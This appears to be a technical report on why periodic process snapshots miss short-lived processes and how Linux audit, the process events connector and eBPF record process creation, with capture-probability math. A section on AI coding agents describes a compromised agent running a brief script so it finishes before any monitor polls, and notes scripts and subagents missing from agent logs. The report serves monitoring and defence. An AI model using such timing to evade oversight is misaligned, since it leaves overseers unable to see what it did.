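# Creation events and periodic snapshots as records of short-lived processes

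## Processes, snapshots and creation events

A process is a running program managed by the operating system, with its own number and memory and a parent process that started it. Administrators often need to know which processes a machine has run, and they can use two kinds of record. A snapshot lists the processes alive at about one moment. A creation event is a record that the operating system issues when a process starts or loads a new program. Every common operating system has a command for taking snapshots, and many monitoring tools take them at regular intervals. A program that starts and exits between two snapshots appears in neither, though it may have changed a file, sent data over the network or used much of the processor's time.

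### The life of a process

On Linux, a process is created when its parent calls fork and the kernel (the core of the operating system) copies the parent. The Linux man-pages' entry for this call, *fork(2)*, lists the differences between the two, including that the child has its own process ID and that its parent ID is the caller's process ID. The child has separate memory, which initially holds the same contents as the parent's. The call then returns the child's process ID in the parent and zero in the child, so the program can use the return value to determine which process it is running in.

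If the parent was a shell, the program that reads and carries out typed commands, the child is at this point a second shell. It switches to a different program by calling exec with that program's path and a list of arguments. According to the Linux man-pages' *execve(2)* (2026), exec replaces the program the process is running with the new one and gives it fresh memory. The process number stays the same. When a user types `ls`, according to Elastic's *The Linux process and session model as part of security alerting*, the shell forks, and the child shell arranges where input and output will go and then executes `ls`, whose code replaces the shell's in the child process.

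Fork and exec do not always come in pairs. A web server may fork a child that handles connections by running the same program, which creates a new process without an exec. A process can also call exec several times and run several programs in turn before it ends. A recorder that watches only exec therefore has no entry for the web server's child. One that watches only fork has an entry for every command typed into a shell, but labels each one "shell".

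In February 2014, the performance engineer Brendan Gregg published a trace from a real system in *Colony Graphs* that shows the order of steps. The system was not Linux, but the steps are the same. A process forks, loads the text-processing program awk about 1.2 milliseconds later, and exits about 41 milliseconds after that. The fork record still has the name of the copied program, `cpu`, and the name `awk` first appears in the exec record.

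When a process exits, the kernel keeps its process number, exit status and resource usage totals so that the parent can collect them with the `wait` call. The Linux man-pages' *wait(2)* calls a process in this state a "zombie". If the parent is already waiting, it collects this record almost at once, and the system then has no entry for the process.

### What a listing reads

Linux shows its current processes under the directory `/proc`. The Linux man-pages' *proc(5)* describes this directory as an interface to the kernel's own data, although it looks like a set of files on disk. Each process has a numbered subdirectory that contains its command line, a link to the program file, the parent's process number and the user. Red Hat's *Directories within /proc/* notes that this subdirectory disappears when the process terminates, though strictly it remains until the parent has collected the process's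 exit status. `/proc` contains only the present state and keeps no earlier ones.

The command `ps` reads these directories and prints the results, which the Linux man-pages' *ps(1)* calls a snapshot of the current processes. The command `top` repeats this every few seconds, and inventory tools do it on a schedule across many machines. One such tool, osquery, presents the state of a machine as database tables, including a table of processes. Its documentation describes retrieval at query time as "lossy", giving the example of a process that runs for a fraction of a moment and that no query on the process table will ever return.

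Taking snapshots repeatedly is called polling, and a polling tool often saves only the differences between one result and the next. In 2015, engineers at Facebook, where osquery originated, gave the example of a query that reads a machine's table of network names every 60 seconds and logs each row added or removed. If somebody changes a row and changes it back before the next query, the two results are identical and the tool logs nothing. A process that starts and exits between two queries is missed for the same reason.

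A snapshot can include a little information about processes that have exited. `ps` has an option that adds the processor time of exited children to their parent's, and the manual recommends it for systems where a parent keeps forking short-lived children. The combined figure does not show how many children there were, their names or when they ran.

### A helper that lives 40 milliseconds

In this report's running example, a shell starts a helper command that runs for 40 milliseconds, about as long as Gregg's awk process, and changes one file. An inventory tool lists the machine's processes every 60 seconds.

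Suppose the tool takes listings at 12:00:00 and 12:01:00, and the shell starts the helper at 12:00:20. The shell is in both listings, but the helper is in neither, so it is a missed process. The changed file is still there at 12:01:00, with a modification time of 12:00:20, so an investigator can establish that something wrote to it. From the listings, the investigator could suspect any process that was alive at both times, but not the helper, which actually changed the file. The gap between listings is 1,500 times as long as the helper's life, so the capture probability (the chance that at least one snapshot falls within that life) is very small.

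A recorder of creation events relies on the kernel code that starts processes. To start the helper, the shell has to run the kernel's fork code, and the child has to run its exec code. If the kernel issues a record whenever that code runs, the helper is recorded however briefly it lives, without a snapshot at 12:00:20. Linux's audit system, Microsoft's Sysmon and tools built on eBPF (a Linux facility for running small, checked programs inside the kernel) can all record process starts. If exits are also recorded, the helper's event stream contains a fork, an exec with the command's name, and an exit 40 milliseconds after the fork.

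A log contains a start record for a process only if recording was already on when the process started. A process that started earlier will have no start record however long it runs, but the next snapshot will list it if it is still running. An event can also occur without a complete record of it reaching the log.

According to Elastic, an investigator wants process records to show "who did what when". That involves several questions, and creation events and periodic snapshots are not equally useful for answering them.

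| Question | A snapshot taken during the process's life | Snapshots only before and after | A creation event |
|---|---|---|---|
| What ran? | The program loaded at that moment | No answer | Each program, as the process loads it |
| When did it start? | Yes | No answer | Yes |
| Which process started it? | The present parent | No answer | The parent at the time of the start |
| Under which user? | Yes | No answer | Yes, if the recorder includes it |
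| With which arguments? | Usually | No answer | Usually, if the recorder reads them in time |
| When did it end? | No answer | No answer | Only with a matching exit event |
| What did it change? | No answer | No answer | No answer |

A snapshot that catches a process describes it fairly well. Apart from timing, its main weakness compared with a creation event is that it may not show the original parent. If a parent exits before its child, the system gives the child a new parent, usually process 1, which starts when the machine boots. A later snapshot then shows the new parent, and the process that started the child may be gone. The creation event is recorded before this change, so it shows the original parent.

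The last row also applies to the running example. The creation event shows that the helper started on the machine at 12:00:20, and it includes the helper's parent and arguments. The file's modification time is also 12:00:20. This is good circumstantial evidence that the helper wrote the file, and it is stronger if the arguments include the file's name. Direct evidence would require a record of the write itself.

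### Gregg's missing processor load

Gregg (2014), in *execsnoop For Linux*, wrote that whenever he could not immediately explain a machine's processor use, he wondered whether short-lived processes were responsible, because tools like `top` that sample at intervals do not show them. The post introduced a Linux version of execsnoop, a tool he had used for years on other systems. The tool prints a line for each exec as it happens, with the process number, the parent's number and the arguments. Gregg tried it on `man ls`, which displays the manual page for `ls`, and found that the command ran nine programs.

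*Demonstrations of execsnoop, the Linux ftrace version*, the examples file for perf-tools' execsnoop, gives an example from Gregg's two-processor server. `top` reported about half of the server's total processor capacity in use, equivalent to one fully busy processor. The processes listed below that figure did not account for it, as the busiest, ec2rotatelogs, was at only 3%. A second tool, which reads system-wide counters, confirmed the total. The total can exceed the sum of the listed processes because it includes all processor time used, while the list covers only processes that are alive when `top` reads `/proc`.

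Gregg then ran execsnoop, and its output scrolled past quickly, showing one shell after another starting lsof, a utility that reports which processes have a file open. Each lsof checked a different file from a series whose names contained the date 15 December 2014 and times ten minutes apart. All the shells had the same parent, ec2rotatelogs (process 7225). This was the culprit, and it had been in `top`'s list from the start, but it looked harmless because its child processes did the work and exited before `top` could list them.

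Even this log has gaps. Each round of the loop uses three process numbers, but execsnoop shows only two processes. The third number may well have gone to a process that was forked but never called exec, which execsnoop does not record. The log also has a question mark in place of the shells' arguments. Neither gap prevented the diagnosis, because Gregg needed only the parent's process number.

Earlier that year, for *Colony Graphs*, Gregg had drawn the same server over the same two seconds twice, once from snapshots a second apart and once from a full trace, and the trace contained many processes that the snapshots lacked. Another machine looked like an ordinary web server in a snapshot, but five minutes of tracing showed a health check that ran 500 processes in about 2.4 seconds. The check ran every ten minutes on every node of a large cloud installation. A search server that forked a process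 for each request created roughly 17,000 in five minutes, or more than 50 a second. These examples show that a snapshot can look normal while missing most of the processes on a machine, but Gregg picked them because they were striking (he called the health check one of the worst cases he had seen), so they don't show how a typical server behaves.

The tool has since moved to eBPF. According to its manual page, bpftrace's *execsnoop.bt* is still useful for finding floods of short-lived processes that are not easy to see in `top`, but some of the execs it prints may have failed, because the tool does not check the result of the call.

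### Why the question arises for AI agents

An AI coding agent runs a language model in a loop. The model requests an action, the surrounding program carries it out, and the result goes back to the model. Most of these actions are commands. In *AgentCgroup*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured 144 software tasks carried out by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with two different models. They describe how such agents fork a subprocess for each tool call (each action the model requests). Shell commands took 4 to 6 seconds on average, and light operations such as reading or editing a file took under half a second. The median task lasted 8.1 minutes, so an inventory tool that lists running processes every 60 seconds would produce about eight listings during the task. In one task, the agent issued the same test command 56 times in a row.

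Individual processes will often be shorter-lived than these averages, because the times run from the model's request to the returned result and a single shell command can start many processes, as `man ls` does. Faster polling catches more short-lived processes but can still miss some. In a test reported in *ExecWeave* (2026), polling every 20 milliseconds caught a child process that lived about 16 milliseconds in 18 of 30 runs, and polling every 500 milliseconds never caught it.

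The agent's own log may not fill the gap, even though the agent requested the command, because the log covers only what the agent software was built to report. In *Agent-Warden*, Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026) point out that a script which an agent writes and runs can start further processes that do not appear in the log. They also consider a compromised agent that runs a temporary script for only a few milliseconds so that it finishes before any monitor polls.

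Agents can also start brief copies of themselves. Zheng and colleagues tested two models. With one of them, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Code handed parts of the work to new agent instances, each with its own task and context, and these calls averaged about 18 seconds. Like the helper, an instance that lasts 18 seconds can start and end between two listings taken a minute apart. It may also not have its own process, so a listing might not show it even while it is running.

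## How much polling misses

The chance that the inventory tool lists the 40-millisecond helper depends on the helper's lifetime, the 60-second interval between listings, and when in that interval the helper starts.

### The capture probability

Let d be the process's lifetime and T the polling interval. Suppose that a snapshot takes no time and that the process starts at a moment unrelated to the schedule, so that the wait until the next snapshot is equally likely to have any length between zero and T. The snapshot catches the process if the wait is shorter than d. When d is less than T, the probability of this is d/T. When d is T or more, at least one snapshot is certain to fall within the process's life. The capture probability is therefore

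p = min(1, d/T)

The chance that a snapshot catches any one run of the helper is 0.04/60, or 1 in 1,500. If the shell ran the helper once an hour, at times unrelated to the snapshots, it would take about 1,040 runs, or 43 days, to reach a 50% chance of seeing it at least once.

Real lifetimes vary, and a common model for them is the exponential distribution, in which a process is as likely to end in the next second whether it has just started or has run for an hour. Most processes then live for less than the mean m, and a few live much longer. Averaging min(1, d/T) over this distribution gives

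p = (m/T)(1 − e^(−T/m))

When m is far below T, this is almost exactly m/T, so only the mean lifetime matters. The two formulas differ most when m equals T. In that case, polling catches every process if all of them live exactly that long, but only 63% if their lifetimes are exponential. Many exponential lifetimes end before a full interval has passed, and longer ones don't make up for them because a process that lives for five intervals still counts only once.

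In the table, the first figure is for processes that all have the stated lifetime, and the figure in brackets is for exponentially distributed lifetimes with that mean. A single figure means the two agree after rounding.

| Lifetime | Polling every 1 s | Every 10 s | Every 60 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 ms | 1% | 0.1% | 0.02% |
| 40 ms | 4% | 0.4% | 0.07% |
| 100 ms | 10% | 1% | 0.2% |
| 1 s | 100% (63%) | 10% | 1.7% |
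| 5 s | 100% (91%) | 50% (43%) | 8% |
| 30 s | 100% (98%) | 100% (85%) | 50% (43%) |
| 1 min | 100% (99%) | 100% (92%) | 100% (63%) |
| 5 min | 100% | 100% (98%) | 100% (91%) |

The shell commands that Zheng and colleagues timed lasted about 5 seconds on average. Polling once a minute would catch roughly one in twelve commands of that length.

Users of monitoring products can mistake a low capture probability for a minimum lifetime. Henk (2018) asked on the forum for one such product, Dynatrace, how long a process had to run before it was detected, and reported from testing that it took a few seconds. A reply explained that Dynatrace measured processes every ten seconds but sent the server a snapshot of current processes only once a minute, so only processes that lived longer than a minute were certain to appear. A process lasting a few seconds would appear on some runs but not on most, so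 a handful of trials could suggest almost any threshold.

Khan (2026), in *Operational Memory Architecture for Kubernetes*, treats such gaps as a structural blind spot. Kubernetes runs programs in containers across many machines, and its smallest unit is a pod, a group of one or more containers. Khan ran a pod for 6 seconds while Prometheus, a monitoring tool, was collecting measurements every 15 seconds, and Prometheus recorded nothing about it. The formula gives such a pod a 40% chance of detection if its start is unrelated to the collection schedule, so the test shows that a complete miss can happen, but a repeat could well have detected the pod.

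*ExecWeave* tests the formula better because it randomized when each child process started relative to the polling schedule and ran each combination 30 times.

| Measured lifetime | Polling interval | Formula | Result in *ExecWeave* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 ms | 500 ms | 3% | 0 of 30 |
| 263 ms | 500 ms | 53% | 13 of 30 (43%) |
| 61 ms | 100 ms | 61% | 21 of 30 (70%) |
| 36 ms | 50 ms | 72% | 17 of 30 (57%) |
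| 16 ms | 20 ms | 82% | 18 of 30 (60%) |
| 513 ms | 500 ms | 100% | 30 of 30 |

With only 30 runs, chance alone can easily shift a result by ten percentage points, and most of the rows fit the formula. The exception is polling every 20 milliseconds, which caught so few processes that chance is unlikely to explain the result. *ExecWeave* notes that delays in scheduling the polling program can make the real interval longer than the configured one, and a real interval of about 27 milliseconds would account for the result. The measured lifetimes may also be slightly too long, since the parent process timed them from launch until it had collected the child's exit status. The formula seems to overestimate how many processes polling catches at the short intervals an administrator would use to find brief processes.

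### Why long-lived processes fill the listing

The processes that a snapshot catches are not typical of those the machine runs. By Little's law, the average number of processes alive equals the rate at which they start multiplied by their mean lifetime. This holds for almost any pattern of starts and lifetimes, as long as the long-run averages are stable. Gregg's search server started about 50 processes a second. If each lived for 40 milliseconds, a snapshot would show about two.

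If a machine starts ten processes a second, of which 99% last 0.1 seconds and 1% last 100 seconds, the brief ones make up only about 9% of a typical snapshot. They start at a rate of 9.9 a second, so on average 9.9 × 0.1, or about one, is alive at any moment. The long ones start at 0.1 a second, so on average 0.1 × 100, or ten, are alive, and a snapshot lists about 11 processes in total. Snapshots also overstate the mean lifetime, which is 1.1 seconds over all the processes that start but 91 seconds over those listed.

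Epidemiologists have the same problem when they survey a population for a disease on a single date, because people who live with the disease for longer are more likely to be in the survey. Addona, Asgharian and Wolfson (2008) use the counterpart of Little's law in *On the incidence-prevalence relation and length-biased sampling*, in which prevalence (the share of people who have the disease) equals incidence (the rate of new cases) times mean duration. They point out that the survey misses people who fell ill and died before it, and that researchers can only speculate about them. Snapshots likewise miss processes that start and exit between them, and we can only speculate about those processes.

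If new cases arise at random at a constant average rate, each case's chance of inclusion is proportional to its duration. *Tree-based methods for length-biased survival data* (2025) calls this condition the stable disease assumption. Processes often don't meet it, because a software build or a health check can start hundreds of them within seconds and then none for minutes. One snapshot may therefore contain many brief processes and the next fifty none.

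The listing's proportions are right for some purposes. An administrator who wants to know which processes are holding memory now doesn't need to count those that have exited. The proportions mislead when the question is about activity. If every process in the example wrote one file during its life, the brief ones would write 99% of the files while making up 9% of the listing. Brief processes can account for just as large a share of processor time, as they did on Gregg's two-processor server, because many long-lived processes spend nearly all their time waiting.

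### Jobs that always run between polls

So far we have assumed that the process starts at a time unrelated to the polling schedule, but many jobs run on schedules of their own. Suppose the shell runs the helper every minute at 20 seconds past, and the inventory tool lists processes on the minute. The helper runs 1,440 times a day, so a capture probability of 1 in 1,500 would suggest about one sighting a day, but the tool will never list it. Polling could miss the health check that Gregg found in the same way. The check ran every ten minutes, which is a whole number of 60-second intervals, so if one listing misses its burst of processes, every later listing will too, as long as both schedules stay the same.

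Alignment can also help polling catch short-lived processes. `ps` runs only briefly, but it normally appears in its own full listings because it is always running when it reads `/proc`.

In *RFC 2330*, a 1998 framework for measuring internet performance, Paxson warns that sampling at fixed intervals may capture only part of a periodic behaviour if the two periods are equal or one is a multiple of the other. Fixed sampling times are also predictable, so something that can briefly change its behaviour can look normal whenever a sample is due. The framework recommends random gaps between samples, preferably drawn from an exponential distribution, because the time since the last sample then doesn't help predict the next one.

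If a tool polls in this way with a mean gap of T, it catches a process of lifetime d with probability 1 − e^(−d/T), whatever schedule the process follows. For the helper this is still 1 in 1,500, but each run now has an independent chance of being caught. With 1,440 runs a day, the tool has a 62% chance of catching the helper at least once in a day and an over 99% chance in a week.

Random gaps can miss longer-lived processes. Exponential gaps have no upper limit, so a process that lives for exactly T has a 63% chance of detection, compared with 100% under fixed polling. Paxson mentions the alternative of drawing gaps uniformly between zero and a maximum. This guarantees detection of any process that outlives the maximum, but the next sample becomes predictable as the time since the last one nears that maximum.

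Some polling tools drift through the schedule by accident. In the simplest method Paxson describes, the program waits, measures and waits again, so the measuring time adds to each interval. A tool that sleeps for 60 seconds after each listing, and takes 0.1 seconds to make one, starts each listing 0.1 seconds later in the minute than the last. It drifts through the whole minute in about ten hours, and each pass has a 40% chance of landing within the helper's 40 milliseconds.

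Taking snapshots at random times keeps a recurring process from always falling between them, but it does little to catch a process that runs only once. According to slides from the SILM workshop (2022) on attacks that change a machine's memory only momentarily, whether random snapshots detect such an attack depends greatly on luck.

### Listings that take time to read

A snapshot also takes time, which the formulas ignore. A tool such as `ps` reads the process numbers in `/proc`, then opens, reads and closes one or more files for each. A process can exit after the tool has read its number but before the tool has opened its files, so the tool never gets its name. A process has to last until the tool has read its details to be listed properly.

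In older versions of Linux, the exit of a short-lived process could also make `ps` miss a long-lived one. According to the description of a 2006 kernel change, *proc: readdir race fix*, `ps` could leave out processes that were alive throughout the reading. This happened when the kernel paused partway through the process list and the process it had stopped at exited before the reading resumed. A report on Red Hat Bugzilla describes a similar symptom on machines with many short-lived processes. `ps` could return nothing for a process that was still running, and software that monitored application health could then treat the application as dead.

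The 2006 change made the kernel go through process numbers in ascending order, and it guarantees that a tool reading the list will see every process that exists throughout the reading. Processes that start or end during the reading may or may not appear. Biederman (2006), the kernel developer who wrote the change, explained on the Linux mailing list that the tool can see a new process only if its number is higher than those already read. A listing can therefore contain two processes that never ran at the same time, if one exits just after the tool reads its entry and the other then starts with a higher number that the tool has not yet reached.

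On a small machine, the reading takes a few milliseconds, so this hardly matters. But a mailing-list message that Ahern (2020) replied to reported a test in which reading one file for each of about 100,000 processes took 0.92 seconds. More than twenty 40-millisecond processes could run one after another in that time.

### The cost of polling faster

To catch every run of the helper, the tool would have to poll at least every 40 milliseconds, or 25 times a second instead of once a minute.

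*How fast is Procfs*, an article by developers who wanted a faster alternative to `/proc`, reports how long `/proc` takes to read. On a machine with about 50,000 processes, reading every process's status file took 0.455 seconds, or about 9 microseconds per process. Including the command lines, which an investigator would want, raised the total to about 0.73 seconds, or 15 microseconds per process. Reading each file takes three requests to the kernel (open, read and close), and the kernel spends much of the reading time turning numbers into text that tools like `ps` then turn back into numbers. The test in the message Ahern replied to was run on a different machine and took almost the same time, 9 microseconds per status file.

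If the scan time per process is similar on smaller machines, scanning both files takes about 6 milliseconds on a server with 400 processes. At 25 scans a second, that uses about 15% of one processor core. With around 2,700 processes, each scan takes the full 40 milliseconds and keeps a core constantly busy. With 50,000, a single scan takes 18 times as long as the helper runs.

Reading more details takes far longer. *kernel: add a netlink interface to get information about processes*, a kernel change proposed in 2015, includes Ahern's measurements for perf, a Linux performance tool that collects information about existing processes before it starts recording. Reading `/proc` took 0.77 seconds for 7,440 tasks (counting each thread separately) and 11.3 seconds for 50,000. Ahern later recalled that on machines with at least 1,000 processors, perf never finished this step while a large software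 build was running.

A carefully written polling tool can avoid most of this work by reading just the list of process numbers and opening files only for numbers that were not there last time. In a profile from *How fast is Procfs*, a run over 50,000 processes took 0.177 seconds, and listing the numbers accounted for about 16% of that, or roughly 0.6 microseconds per process. On the server with 400 processes, 25 such scans a second would use less than 1% of a core, plus the time to read the new entries. Some tools also start a scan when a file changes instead of waiting for a timer. CPU time is therefore a weak argument against fast polling on an ordinary server, though it remains a serious one on a very large machine.

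The stronger objection to polling more often is that it can still miss processes. If a poll first finds the helper 39 milliseconds into its life, the tool has one millisecond left to read its command line. The interval therefore has to be shorter than the process's lifetime by at least the time the read takes, and on a busy machine the poll may run late. Processes also have no minimum lifetime. Catching one that lives for 2 milliseconds would require 500 scans a second, but on the server with 400 processes a scan of both files takes about 6 milliseconds. Khan makes the same point about Prometheus, where a shorter interval makes a miss less likely but only lowers the threshold below which misses can occur.

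Complete tools also do more than scan `/proc`, and their total overhead can be large. *ExecWeave* timed the same tasks with and without its polling collector. One task took 4.1 seconds alone and 6.7 seconds with the collector running, and a very short one went from 0.09 to 0.47 seconds. Polling for processes caused only part of this slowdown, because the times include starting and stopping the collector, which also watched files and network connections.

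Other tools reduce overhead by varying the polling rate. *denet, A lightweight command-line tool for process monitoring in benchmarking and beyond* (2025) describes a monitor that by default polls every 100 milliseconds during the first second of a program's run, then slows gradually to one poll per second by the ten-second mark. This works well for measuring the program itself, but it makes the chance of detecting a child process depend on when the child starts. A child that lasts 40 milliseconds has a 40% chance of being detected in the first second but only a 4% chance after the tenth. In a long run, most of the children may well start after the tool has slowed down.

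### Estimating how many processes ran

Polling can still be used to estimate how many processes ran. If a process had a 1 in 600 chance of being captured, one sighting of it can represent 600 similar processes. Adding up 1/p over all the processes sighted, where p is each one's capture probability, gives a total that is correct on average. Statisticians call this the Horvitz–Thompson estimator.

On the machine that starts ten processes a second, 35,640 brief ones run in an hour. Each lasts 0.1 seconds, so a tool that polls once a minute has a 1/600 chance of catching any given one and records about 59 of them on average. Multiplying the number of sightings by 600 gives an estimate of the total that is typically within about 13% of the true number, or within 3% over a full day. Polling can therefore estimate the total well even though it misses more than 99% of the processes, but the kernel's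 running count of forks gives a total without any sampling.

The calculation requires p, and therefore each process's lifetime. A listing shows when a process started, which gives its age so far but not its total lifetime. Addona and colleagues faced the same difficulty in estimating the rate of new dementia cases from a 1991 survey of 10,263 elderly Canadians, 821 of whom had the condition. They needed records of how long those 821 people survived, up to the study's second phase in 1996, and had to assume that the rate had been constant. A polling tool can follow long-lived processes in this way, but a brief one is gone by the next listing, which shows only that it ended at some point in the interval.

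If the tool assumes that lifetimes are exponential, it can estimate the mean lifetime m from its own listings and put it into the formula, because the processes in a listing would then have an average age of m. On the example machine, this would give an estimate of about 45 seconds, because long-lived processes dominate the listings, while the true mean lifetime is 1.1 seconds. No weighting can recover a job that always runs between polls, because its capture probability is zero and there are no sightings to weight.

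Even knowing p exactly does not help with a single event. Suppose the helper runs once. In 1,499 cases out of 1,500, the tool misses it and the estimate is zero runs. In the remaining case, the tool records it once and the estimate is 1,500 runs. The estimates average exactly one, the true count, but an investigator sees only one of these cases.

A good estimate of the total also doesn't tell an investigator which process made a particular change. Someone who finds that a file changed at 12:00:20 may know that about 600 processes start on the machine every minute and that nearly all of them are missing from the listings. That is a good reason to doubt that the listings include the process responsible, but it doesn't help identify the missing processes.

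The risk of identifying the wrong process is greatest when the data contain exactly one plausible candidate. *ExecWeave* has an optional component that links a command requested by an agent to a process seen on the machine. It looks for processes with a matching program or matching arguments within a short window, at most three seconds by default, and makes a link only if it finds exactly one. When the experimenters gave it several matching processes, it correctly made no link. When they removed the true process from the data and left one other match, it could link the command to the wrong process. Polling leaves the same kind of gap in the data, most often by missing the briefest processes.

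## How operating systems report process starts

Creation events don't have the timing gaps of polling, and operating systems can record them in several ways. Each mechanism generates its records at particular points in the kernel's code, which affects what the records contain and which process starts they omit.

To compare them, suppose that the user in the running example types `helper settings.conf` at 12:00:20, and that the shell is process 4100 and the helper is process 4101.

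### Linux audit

The Linux audit system is part of the kernel and reports on system calls, the requests that programs make to the kernel to open a file, start a process and so on. A companion program called auditd writes its records to disk. As Elastic's *Linux detection engineering with Auditd* points out, auditd logs little until an administrator loads rules. This rule covers most program starts:

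`-a always,exit -F arch=b64 -S execve -k starts`

Execve is the system call behind exec, and `exit` refers to the end of that call, not the end of the process. The `-k` option labels the records so they are easier to find later. According to *auditctl(8)*, a rule with `always` makes the kernel collect information when the call begins and write a record when it ends. When a successful execve ends, the new program is in memory but has not run any instructions. The kernel therefore writes the helper's record before the helper does anything, and would do so even if the helper exited at its first instruction.

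One execve produces several records with the same time stamp and serial number. Red Hat's *Understanding Audit Log Files* describes the four records of a similar event, a user's failed attempt to open a protected file. An execve event has the same structure, with an extra record for the arguments. For the helper, the records would contain the following.

| Record type | Content |
|---|---|
| SYSCALL | Whether the call succeeded, process number 4101, parent number 4100, the user, the user who originally logged in, and the program's path |
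| EXECVE | The arguments, `helper` and `settings.conf` |
| CWD | The directory the process was working in |
| PATH | The path, owner and permissions of each file involved in loading the program |
| PROCTITLE | The command line again, in hexadecimal |

The original login is useful because each process inherits it even after the user switches accounts, according to Red Hat. In a May 2020 log from the mailing-list thread *What value gets stored in a3 when -S execve?*, a command runs as root, the account with full system privileges, but its original login is `administrator`. An ordinary `ps` listing would show only root as the user.

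A search of the same log can easily go wrong. The user ran a script called `toolkit-version-show`, but its EXECVE record lists `/usr/bin/perl` as the program and the script's path as an argument, because the kernel runs a script by loading its interpreter. Also, in the EXECVE record the label `a0` is the program's name, while in the SYSCALL record it is the memory address where the kernel found the path.

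An event can have two argument lists. In *Multiple EXECVE records*, Paris (2009) replied to a user whose log of a service restart had two EXECVE records with the same serial number. One had four arguments, ending in `restart`, and the other had only the first three. A program that reads the log and keeps only one list per event could lose `restart`, the argument that shows what the command did.

The kernel sends these records to auditd over netlink, a message channel between the kernel and ordinary programs, and auditd appends them to a file. In *What You Need to Know About Linux Auditing*, Nyckowski (2022) writes that the records go to the kernel's general message log if auditd isn't running, and warns that only one program can read the audit messages at a time. osquery can replace auditd as that reader, but users should turn auditd off first, according to osquery's documentation. According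 to the same documentation, the system's logging service, journald, is an exception to the one-reader rule and can collect the audit records too.

The rule above covers only calls from 64-bit programs, so it misses some program starts. Many 64-bit machines can also run 32-bit programs, which number their system calls differently. In the log that Paris replied to, call number 11 is execve because the caller was a 32-bit program. For a 64-bit program on a PC, 11 is a request to release memory. In *audit.rules(7)*, Grubb (2023) therefore advises writing two rules, one for 32-bit programs and one for 64-bit programs. A program can also start another with a related call, execveat, which osquery watches alongside execve.

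A rule on execve also misses forks without an exec, such as the web server's. In *How to track process invocation history using audit*, KaiGai (2011) tried to write a rule for fork to draw a tree of which process had started which. The rule-loading program rejected the first version and accepted the second, but nothing appeared in the log. This is probably because the standard C library on Linux implements its fork function with a different system call, clone, so a rule on fork matches hardly any forks. Grubb suggests checking for this kind of mistake by running a test program under strace, which prints the system calls a program makes.

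A rule that covers clone and its variants records forks, but it also records every new thread, because Linux creates threads with the same calls. The parent makes the call, so the process ID in the record is the parent's, and the child's ID is in the return value field.

Auditing also has to be on before a process starts. A user complained in Red Hat Bugzilla's *existing processes aren't audited when audit is enabled* that turning on auditing had no effect on programs already running. Steve Grubb, who wrote the audit tools, replied in 2006 that he and his colleagues had designed it that way. If the shell started before auditing was on, the kernel would still record the helper, because process 4101 is new. But if the user typed `exec helper settings.conf`, the shell would load the helper into its own process, 4100, and the kernel would not record it. The remedy, according to linuxmanpag.es'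 *auditd(8)*, is a setting that turns on auditing at boot. The rules also need to be in a file that the system loads at boot, because rules typed in by hand disappear at the next restart.

### The process events connector

Linux has a simpler mechanism that sends a short notice for each fork, exec and exit. *Process Events Connector* (Helsley, 2005) introduced it by combining two earlier kernel patches, for forks and exits, and adding notices for execs and changes of user. The intended uses included accounting, security and activity monitors such as `top`.

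The kernel sends the fork notice after linking the child to its parent but before letting the child run. Helsley moved the notice to this point from a later one. If the child could run first, a very short-lived one might load a program and exit before the kernel reported it. The kernel sends the exec notice after the new program has loaded successfully, so failed attempts don't produce one. It sends the exit notice after storing the exit code, just before telling the parent that the child has ended.

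For the helper, a listening program would receive three notices.

| Notice | Process information |
|---|---|
| Fork | Parent 4100, child 4101 |
| Exec | Process 4101 |
| Exit | Process 4101, exit code 0 |

Each notice also has a sequence number and the number of the processor it came from. None includes the program's name, arguments or path. The 2005 version also lacked a timestamp, which later kernels include. From the notices, a listener can tell that process 4100 started a process that loaded some program and exited without an error. To identify the program, the listener has to look in `/proc` before the helper exits.

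The connector reports processes that fork without loading a program, which an audit rule on execve misses. It also reports new threads, which a listener can filter out because a new thread's number differs from its process's number. Several programs can listen at once. If none is listening, the kernel doesn't create the notices, so a program that starts listening at 12:01:00 cannot retrieve notices from 12:00:20.

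Until recently, a listener had to receive every type of notice. In March 2023, Anjali Kulkarni of Oracle proposed kernel patches that would let it choose which types to receive. Brauner's reply, *Process connector bug fixes & enhancements* (2023), quotes Kulkarni's timings. The last column below is the total time divided by the number of notices.

| Notices handled | Total time | Time per notice |
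|---|---|---|
| 8,000 forks, 8,000 execs and 8,000 exits | 200 ms | 8.3 µs |
| 8,000 forks and 8,000 exits | 150 ms | 9.4 µs |
| 8,000 exits | 70 ms | 8.8 µs |

The time per notice hardly changes, so a listener saves time roughly in proportion to the notices it gives up.

Kulkarni wanted the change for Oracle's database, which runs hundreds of thousands of short-lived processes. A monitoring program has to clean up after any that die without exiting properly, and it found them by scanning `/proc` every three seconds. Each scan took about 50 milliseconds for 8,000 processes and 500 milliseconds for 100,000. Kulkarni wrote that ending these scans would save 10 seconds an hour for 100,000 processes, but this looks like a mistake for 10 minutes, since 1,200 half-second scans take 600 seconds. Kulkarni had also tried pidfds, handles that let one program wait for another to end, but following 8,000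 exits with them took 200 milliseconds instead of 70.

The patches added a notice that the kernel would send only when a process exits with an error code. That suits the database, where such exits should be rare. It would be useless to the investigator in the running example, because the helper exited normally after changing the file, and a program listening only for this notice would have no record of the helper.

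### eBPF

The kernel's developers decided what audit and connector records contain, but eBPF lets a monitoring tool's developer choose the contents by attaching a small program to a point in the kernel's code. The kernel runs the program every time execution reaches that point.

The kernel has built-in points at process forks, successful execs and exits where a program can be attached. When the shell forks, the program attached at the fork point runs after the kernel has created process 4101 but before that process can run. It reads the parent's and child's process numbers from the kernel's process structure, the block of memory where the kernel keeps information about a process. It then copies them, along with the time, into a ring buffer, which is a fixed-size queue in memory. At the exec point, an attached program can add the user and the new program's name, and at the exit point it can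 add the exit code. A collecting program outside the kernel reads the queue and writes the log.

The helper, process 4101, cannot exit while the eBPF program is copying its details, because it must wait for that program to finish. The collector might not read the queue until after the helper has exited, but by then the details are in the record. Copying the arguments takes a separate step because they are in the helper's memory, not the kernel's process structure.

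osquery's eBPF version, which needs Linux 4.18 or later, follows system calls instead of using these three points. It has to match the beginning of each call with its end, because the arguments are available at the beginning and the result only at the end. It also uses an older kind of queue, with separate memory for each processor.

Execsnoop is the clearest example of how recording process starts at a single point affects the output. *execsnoop.bt(8)* (Gregg, 2018) describes a version that runs at the start of the execve call, before the kernel has tried to load the program, so its output can include failed attempts.

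Suppose the helper is in the third directory the system searches for programs. The user could change the file in any of these ways.

| Command | New processes | Lines from execsnoop |
|---|---|---|
| `helper settings.conf` | 1 | 1 |
| `env helper settings.conf` | 1 | 4 |
| `echo on > settings.conf` | 0 | 0 |
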